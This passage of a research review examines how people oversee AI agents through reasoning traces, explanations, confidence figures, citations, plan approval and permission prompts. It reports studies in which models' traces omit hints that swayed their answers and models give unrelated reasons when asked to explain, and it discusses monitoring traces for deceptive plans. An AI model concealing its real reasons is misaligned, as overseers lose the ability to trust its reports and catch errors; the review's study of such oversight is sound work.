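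The accuracy figures probably overstate the damage a little. Visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was usually the better choice, so the groups that saw it had less room to improve in the second. The task was also artificial, with simple ratings and no feedback. Even so, the participants were told exactly what the AI was missing, whereas a clerk usually has to notice that herself.

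### Mistakes inside the reasoning

One argument for showing reasoning is that a reader can spot a bad step and doubt the answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how people respond to bad steps. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, with a model's answer and reasoning for every question. Half of the reasoning contained a planted flaw. Some of it also ended with a sentence expressing confidence or hesitation, unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

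Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The tone of the closing sentence mattered at least as much, since participants accepted 96% of answers that ended with a confident sentence and 84% of those that ended with a hesitant one. A confident closing sentence can therefore offset much of the suspicion that a visible mistake should raise.

It is also unclear whether suspicion was the right response. In the researchers' published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then contradicts itself and reaches the correct answer, "no". A person who rejects that answer has noticed a real mistake but made the wrong decision. If the other questions followed this pattern, the 8-point drop was an increase in false alarms. For the clerk, a misread date in the trace for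 claim 37 is a reason to check the receipt, but it doesn't show that $212 is wrong.

The timing of the reasoning made no reliable difference. Some participants saw it immediately, some after a short delay and some only if they pressed a button. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Lim and colleagues compared six formats for laying out a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the reasoning traces and asked 50 people to find the faulty step, if there was one. Afterwards, participants chose their favourite format.

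| Format | Chose it as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with little working | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a score for agreement between several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
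| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. The researchers interpret this as a mismatch between what people like and what helps them.

That conclusion needs some care because the numbers are small. Thirteen people preferred the plan and eleven preferred plain steps, which is hardly a difference. Each participant saw each format once in the error-finding task, so each percentage is probably based on about 25 judgements or fewer, and the gap between the lowest and highest false alarm rates is about three responses. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance. Participants' opinions were also partly right, since the format they most often named as best for locating errors, the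 series of smaller problems, came second.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that presenting reasoning in a structured layout can help people check it. They gave 125 students worked solutions to school mathematics problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive layouts. One layout showed the steps one at a time and gave matching quantities the same colour, another resembled computer code, and the third drew the steps as a diagram. Students found the faulty step 66% of the time with ordinary text and 79% to 85% of the time with the interactive layouts. They took about a minute per problem whichever layout they used.

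Nine of every ten solutions in that experiment contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time. Students using the best layout were right 85.6% of the time. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about false alarms, and its figures for locating the faulty step are more informative than those for overall accuracy.

The two experiments may have produced different results on structure because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made each step easier to find and compare with the problem. Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format, so the text also changed, and some formats added a plan or template that readers had to connect to the reasoning steps. If so, designers should make individual steps easy to check and be wary of headings and plans that mainly make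 the reasoning look organised.

### Whether the trace describes what produced the answer

Even if people can use the reasoning they see, it may be the wrong thing to look at. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports the factors that actually influenced the answer, and a trace can be clear and correct without being faithful.

Suppose an employee writes "I make this $212" on a receipt, and the agent copies that figure. Its trace might still show a currency conversion that arrives at $212. The clerk could check the conversion for mistakes, so even an unfaithful trace has some use. But the clerk wouldn't learn that the agent tends to copy employees' totals, which may have affected other claims in the batch.

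Researchers cannot directly observe what influenced a model's answer, so they usually add an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change. Researchers then calculate the faithfulness rate, which is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

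In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), using 498 questions and six types of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, it averaged 53.9%. Young also describes an influential 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found faithfulness rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

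These rates depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same traces gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also artificial, so the rates don't apply directly to expense claims. But the rates do show that a designer cannot assume that a model's reasoning is faithful, and that faithfulness varies greatly between models.

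Traces are still more informative than the answers that follow them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. The hint appeared in the trace in about 88% of cases, but in the answer in only 33%. In more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence visible in the trace. The comparison relied on keywords, so it counted any trace that mentioned the hint, even if the trace didn't state that the model had followed it.

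Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is no substitute for showing its reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, so traces do affect what a model concludes. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

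The full trace is worth keeping for someone investigating why an agent went wrong, even though it is an incomplete record. There is much less reason to show it to every user, because a user who takes a tidy trace as proof of how the agent worked will sometimes be wrong.

### Why developers show summaries

The developers have given several reasons for withholding full traces, and helping users catch errors isn't prominent among them. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the model's reasoning.

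The monitoring argument for showing a summary is the least obvious. A company may want to search traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to deceive the user. This works best if the company has not trained the model to keep its traces presentable, since such training could teach it to leave out the incriminating parts. But without that training, traces may contain things the company would not want customers to read. Showing customers a summary lets the company avoid the training and still control what they see. The competitive argument is presumably that rivals could use full traces to train their own models.

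Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its raw reasoning visible, but warned that the text might be misleading or half-formed, might not reflect what drove the answer, and might help people get around the model's safeguards. With Claude 4, a few months later, it switched to summaries and gave preventing misuse as a reason.

These are sensible reasons for a developer, but they don't make a summary a better basis for checking an answer. A summary can also leave out details that the full trace includes. If the trace mentions that the agent relied on the employee's own total, and the summary keeps only the currency conversion, the clerk won't see the most useful sentence. None of the experiments described here measured how often that happens. A company that deploys an agent should find out whether its supplier provides full traces or only summaries before it plans to use them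 in investigations.

### Control, correction and feeling heard

The best argument for showing reasoning is that users can then correct it. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants who had extra information could only accept or overrule the AI. An agent that shows its premises and accepts corrections could use that information.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this. It arranges a model's reasoning as a tree of topics, lets the user edit or delete any part, and pauses to ask for missing context. Sixteen people used it to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents mismanage their money. They also used a simpler display that showed the reasoning as ordinary, editable text.

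On seven-point scales, the tree raised participants' sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 and their awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25. Their satisfaction with the final response did not reliably change. When asked about a friend who was taking advantage of them, one participant added that the friend tended to "gaslight", and the model's advice then covered how to deal with that.

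Participants rarely edited the reasoning unless the prototype asked them for something. All of them responded when it paused for context, but only four added their own experiences or opinions to the ordinary text. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the questions rather than the visible reasoning. But one participant took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether people made better decisions.

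Visible reasoning can also make a conversation feel more supportive. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot. Some participants saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the chatbot replied. In the panel, the chatbot promised empathy in one version and expert, evidence-based guidance in another. It followed the same instructions for writing its replies in every group.

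The empathetic text raised ratings of the chatbot's empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100, and the expert text raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. The gain in perceived empathy has some value in itself for someone who wants to feel heard, and several participants said the pause made them feel the chatbot was taking them seriously. Others found it fake or patronising, and participants were not reliably more eager to use the chatbot again.

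The gain in trust is more troubling, because nothing in the procedure had made the advice more reliable. The panel showed only a statement of good intentions that the researchers had asked a model to write, not any reasoning. One participant nevertheless said that it "affirmed" that the information came from sources the chatbot considered reliable.

Showing reasoning only on request keeps some of these benefits and demands little attention from people who don't want it. In the study by Pang and colleagues, 11 of the 16 participants said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning in everyday use, and a clerk with 100 claims to process is unlikely to read it more often. No experiment described here shows that people make better decisions when they click a button to see the reasoning than when it appears automatically, so the main argument for the button is that it saves attention.

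For the expense agent, the evidence favours keeping the reasoning closed by default and letting the clerk open it for a doubtful claim. Next to the reasoning, the agent should let the clerk add a missing fact and recalculate. A clerk who remembers the trade fair could then enter the higher hotel rate once and have the agent apply it to every claim from that week.

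## Explaining an answer, stating confidence and citing sources

A clerk who doesn't open the model's reasoning still has to decide whether to pay $212 on claim 37. The agent can give reasons for that amount, state how confident it is as a figure, and link to the documents behind it. Each of these can make the amount look better supported, whether or not it is correct. Their effect on the clerk's catch rate depends largely on how much time and effort it takes to check whether the amount is right.

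### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains overreliance as a choice about effort. Someone who receives an answer from an AI can do the task alone, check the answer or accept it without checking it. Accepting it takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, often without noticing, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. If checking the explanation takes about as long as the task itself, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

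The researchers tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the route to it highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, showing the route made no detectable difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze of that size takes longer than checking whether a highlighted route goes through a wall.

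The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the researchers wrote the same route out in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as when they saw no route at all. In another version, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

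The mazes were close to a best case for explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. An agent that misreads a receipt can still produce a calculation that looks right, and it can't highlight a mistake it hasn't noticed.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier research and judged whether the explanation in each allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when shown only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. This pattern fits their argument well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had come out.

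In one of their examples, software predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and lists the facts that counted most towards its prediction, such as earlier convictions. A judge can consider whether the list sounds sensible but can't use it to check the prediction, because a wrong prediction could come with an equally sensible list.

Expense claims contain both kinds of question. If the agent shows "€200 × 1.06 = $212" beside an image of the receipt, the clerk can check the arithmetic and the euro amount in seconds. But if the agent explains that a dinner was a business expense because the restaurant is near a client's office, the clerk can't confirm that without asking the employee.

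Fok and Weld also argue that, for this purpose, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the receipt, the exchange rate and the policy limit are all correct, the amount is correct too, even if the model copied it from the employee's note.

### Explanations that mostly persuade

Many early experiments found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together about 75%. With such a gap, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

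Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered LSAT questions. About 100 people were assigned to each display. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

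That small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there without help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. Participants followed the AI's predictions more often when given a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not reliably change.

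Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23), so on average, leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have produced better results than combining them.

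Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference to those averages. However, the results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages, like those for earlier automated systems, may hide tasks in which a feature helps. If most of the explanations resembled those on Fok and Weld's list, few let people check an answer easily. The finding is better evidence against adding explanations by default than against using the kind that worked in the large mazes.

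In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone. Newer explanations may be better, but explanations that simply persuade people to accept the AI's answer could also produce this result whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways, and because the analysis does not correct for the number of comparisons.

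### Arguments on both sides

An explanation that gives only reasons to accept an answer is poorly suited to finding errors. Palod and colleagues' experiment with engineering entrance problems tested reasoning traces, summaries and two kinds of explanation written after the answer. For the one-sided kind, the researchers gave a second model the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the two-sided kind, the second model wrote reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

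| | Answer only | One-sided explanation | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 60.4% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 45.8% | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| Discrimination index d' | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Participants said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer | not asked | 83% | 72% |

The for-and-against version had the highest catch rate of any display in the experiment, and people who saw it also accepted more correct answers than those who saw no explanation. But the full reasoning trace led to the same overall accuracy (60.4%) and a d' of about 0.6, so the figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the for-and-against version really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its seven-point gain in catch rate over the answer alone could also easily be chance in such a small experiment.

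The one-sided explanation had the lowest catch rate, but participants most often rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They did so even though the model that wrote the explanation had played no part in reaching that answer. Only 56.5% of responses rated the real reasoning trace as helpful for this.

Reasons against an answer can also be too vague to use. In the researchers' published example, the AI's answer is correct, and the case against it lists possible mistakes, such as misapplying a rule or forgetting a factor, that could occur in almost any calculation. A clerk who reads "the limit may not apply" has to work out why, but can quickly check a specific reason such as "the receipt lists two guests, and the limit is for one."

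### Making users answer first

Designers can also change what people do before they see an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that interrupt the habit of accepting an AI's suggestions. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One design required people to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

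Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more, so the designs may do least for the clerks most inclined to approve everything.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs that reduced overreliance also made people follow correct suggestions less often. At least part of the reduction may therefore have come from people rejecting answers more readily, whether right or wrong, rather than from better judgement.

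Answering first can also make people hold on to their own mistakes. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally an explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, those who had been least sure of their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% of those who had been most sure. Relying on confidence in this way is sensible if people know when they are right, but the students solved only 37% of the puzzles alone and still rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average. Their accuracy rose to 50% once they saw the AI's answer. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

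The main objection for the expense clerk is time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 amounts would add 50 minutes, and if the clerk had to work out every amount first, there would be no reason to use the agent. The company could reserve the procedure for a few large claims, where a mistake costs more than the extra work.

### What a stated probability can do

A confidence figure doesn't explain why an amount might be wrong, but it is quick to read. In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with confidence figures on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. One group saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and another saw it with the AI's probability for each possible answer. A third group saw only the answer, and a fourth saw the answer with a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it. The third experiment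 used LSAT questions. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of every ten problems.

The researchers measured how often people chose the correct answer when the AI's answer was wrong. This measure is stricter than the catch rate, because rejecting the AI's answer and then choosing another wrong one doesn't count.

| | Written explanation | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: correct AI answers accepted | 84.2% | 75.8% |
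| Visual puzzles: recovered from wrong AI answers | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions: correct AI answers accepted | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| LSAT questions: recovered from wrong AI answers | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| LSAT questions: overall accuracy | 72.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people recovered from errors more than twice as often when shown probabilities as when shown explanations. This is weak evidence for replacing explanations with percentages, because the difference across the four kinds of support was not statistically significant (p = .055), and neither was the difference in overall accuracy. Also, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised image-recognition network produced the probabilities, so the two groups may have faced errors that were not equally easy to spot.

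On the LSAT questions, by contrast, people who saw explanations were much more accurate than those who saw probabilities or only the answer (48.5%), and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The argument in an LSAT question is on the page, so readers can check each step of an explanation against it. This is hard to do when the explanation describes a picture.

Cohen and colleagues' gain in accuracy on LSAT questions is large enough to take seriously, but 20 students per group are too few to overrule earlier findings on written arguments. Bansal and colleagues found no reliable gain from explanations on LSAT questions, and summaries of GPT-5's reasoning did not help people with similar problems in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. Both experiments had many more participants. The LSAT results from Cohen and colleagues also probably contain a misprint, since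 the test statistics for recovery and accuracy are identical.

A stated probability is most useful when it separates outputs that need checking from those that don't. Suppose the expense agent marks 60 of the 100 amounts "90% sure" and the other 40 "65% sure", and these figures are well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the first group and 65% of the second are right. The first group then contains 6 errors and the second 14, so the clerk could find up to 14 of the 20 errors by checking only 40% of the amounts. Marking all 100 amounts "80% sure" would be equally well calibrated but wouldn't show the clerk which ones to check.

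Even with good probabilities, the clerk still can't tell which 6 of the 60 "90% sure" amounts are wrong. According to a summary by Palod and colleagues, a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores made people's trust match the AI's reliability more closely. But their decisions became no more accurate, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

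Bad calibration does the most damage when people use a fixed cut-off. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 90 people mentioned using the AI's confidence, and about a quarter of them described such a rule, usually with a cut-off between 80% and 100%. One trusted any answer above 85%. If the expense agent were overconfident and marked the two groups "99% sure" and "95% sure", a clerk with an 85% cut-off would approve everything. But the order would still be right, so a clerk who started with the least certain amounts would check the group with more errors first. Sorting the payment sheet by confidence is therefore safer than printing a percentage beside each amount and leaving clerks to choose a cut-off.

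Sorting also fails if the agent is as confident about its wrong answers as its right ones. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. People who saw these probabilities were right 47% of the time, no better than people who saw only the answer. The image-recognition network usually spread its probabilities over several answers, which may be one reason they looked more useful. Before displaying confidence, a company should check the agent's confidence against its accuracy on a batch of old claims whose correct amounts are known.

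Software may also use a probability better than people do. On the visual puzzles, participants who read the probabilities themselves achieved 60.5% accuracy. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the second, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. They used data from 20 people and did not test a working system, but the result suggests using confidence to decide which claims reach the clerk at all.

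Clerks might learn to use confidence figures better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations and confidence can help people learn when to follow an AI. But people need feedback to learn this. Participants in Bansal's review tasks found out after every decision whether they were right, while a clerk who approves a wrong amount may never find out.

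### Whether people open the sources

Unlike an explanation or a confidence percentage, a source can give the user evidence the model didn't write. That benefit depends on someone looking at the source. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a website their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were taken at random from answers to earlier questions. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

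Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. The researchers' interpretation is that these participants checked because they already had doubts, but they may instead have been disappointed by what they found. The extra trust was greatest among people who did not check them.

Sources may also help people reject wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on general knowledge questions. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. This is compatible with citations raising trust on average, because they can still help people who read them notice a mistake.

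The layout of sources affects how people use them. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Each person used one of four layouts, all of which marked citations in the text and gave the same details about each source.

| Layout | Times a participant opened a source to read | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
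| List hidden behind a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that appears when the pointer is over a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| List at the end of each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar with each source beside its citation | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The chatbot showed each participant about 26 citations, and the session typically took 23 minutes, so people read very little in any layout. They mostly hovered over citations to see the previews. People may look at citations even less in ordinary use, because this task required everyone to cite at least four sources. Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking, though, because someone who has read the relevant sentence on a pop-up card may not need to open the page.

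The pop-up card fitted most easily into the work, and its users often returned to writing right after inserting a citation. With the sidebar, people more often stopped writing to look at sources. The layout did not reliably affect how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they thought it was.

He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar was associated with lower scores than the hidden list when the chatbot gave few citations, and higher scores when it gave many. Based on the published estimates, the two layouts would score equally at around 20 citations over the whole conversation. But the researchers did not control how many citations each person saw, and people who asked for more evidence may have written better essays anyway. They also planted no false claims, so the experiment can't show which layout helps people catch errors.

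The cost-benefit account suggests showing the evidence itself on the screen. A clerk who gets only a link to a 40-page travel policy still has to find the rule. If the payment sheet shows the hotel clause and a cropped image of the receipt beside the amount, the clerk can compare all three without opening anything. Fok and Weld cite a passage from a trusted source as a rare example of highlighted text that lets a reader verify an answer. The software should copy the passage directly from the document, because a model asked to quote it could misquote it.

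Even an exact quotation shows only what the agent found. If the policy allows a higher hotel rate during trade fairs and the agent misses that clause, it will quote the ordinary limit accurately beside claim 37 but still get the amount wrong. A clerk who checks the amount only against the quoted clause will approve it.

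## Asking the user to approve a plan or an action

Explanations, confidence figures and sources help the clerk judge an amount that the agent has already worked out. At a checkpoint, the agent shows what it intends to do and waits for an answer before going ahead, so the clerk can prevent a mistake. This only works if the clerk notices the mistake before approving.

### Two kinds of checkpoint

Users usually approve a plan once, before the work starts. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the project's files and writes out what it proposes to do. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a version for Microsoft Excel, which they describe in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026). The agent first asks about anything unclear, then lists up to seven one-sentence steps. If the user leaves a question unanswered, the agent makes an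 assumption and states it in the plan. The user can edit, reorder or delete steps, or run only the first few before deciding about the rest.

A permission prompt covers a single action and can appear at any point in the work. The simplest kind is a short description with two buttons, such as "Email payments.csv to the travel agency? Allow / Deny". Coding agents often show the command they are about to run, which can be even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

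Users can catch different mistakes when approving a plan than when approving an action. A plan can show which exchange rate the expense agent will use, while a prompt asking to enter $212 for claim 37 would not. But a plan can't show that the agent will misread a receipt or attach the wrong file to an email.

### Approving and editing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of checkpoint in one experiment, in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. Separately, about half approved each action as it came up, and could give feedback or choose a different action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model.

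| Tasks completed correctly | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, often badly executed) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Neither kind of involvement reliably improved results overall, but the individual tasks show why each can help. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who approved its actions had a chance to stop that.

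Editing also did harm in the alarm task, where the plan was already correct and people who could change it got worse results. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell slightly when people could edit the plans.

After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Their answers matched the plan's quality about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Among people who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Involving people also made no reliable difference to their answers on trust questionnaires, but it increased their workload and lowered their confidence in the plans and actions they had worked on.

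Some of the flaws, such as the combined currency step, were hard to spot without knowing how the agent worked. A newer agent would also write better plans and follow them more reliably. But the experiment gives no reason to think that people would be better at spotting the remaining flaws, and a newer agent's plans would probably look at least as convincing.

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft had 24 people work on open-ended spreadsheet tasks with and without plan mode. The finished workbooks were similar, but with plan mode people spent less effort refining them and rated the tool better for creativity and collaboration. The researchers attribute these benefits mainly to the agent's questions and the interface. If so, a designer could get much of the benefit by having the agent ask a few good questions, even if users barely read the plan that follows.

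Many users barely read the plan. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then checked the code line by line. Focusing on the code can be sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse, but another practitioner said that reading a section he had skipped would have saved him 30 minutes later.

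Even a user who reads a plan carefully can miss a problem with it. One practitioner described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan pointed to the restriction, just as nothing in the expense agent's plan would remind the clerk of the trade-fair hotel rate.

Felder and colleagues built a prototype that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests as separate items that developers can challenge or edit. Sixteen developers compared it with the standard plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the prototype, a larger share of their comments was about what the software should do and how to test it. These are better comments to make on a plan, but they don't show that the developers caught more errors. The developers also felt more in control with the prototype but took longer. Approving a plan doesn't ensure that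 the agent will follow it, since agents often depart from their plans.

### Permission prompts and habituation

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The difference doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, because a plan contains many decisions that they might want to change, while most prompts are for harmless commands that they are right to approve.

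A better test is to plant a command that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check that reviews each action before the agent takes it blocked 89% of the same commands.

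Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the tendency to respond less to something seen repeatedly, would produce this decline. But testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been more tired, or may have worked differently from those who had seen only a few.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a deleted file wouldn't have hurt them, and people might be more careful with their own projects. The company didn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in this experiment, so we don't know how many false alarms came with its 89% catch rate. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, though,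 they would miss more than half.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they can't show how often either practice leads to harm.

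Developers describe the same pressures. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts.

| How practitioners said they handle prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
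| Check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Check more carefully when the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

The share who say they read carefully is much higher than the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but people may well overestimate their own attention. Many practitioners try to save their attention for riskier requests. That is reasonable if risky requests look risky, but it fails when a dangerous command resembles the previous fifty. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

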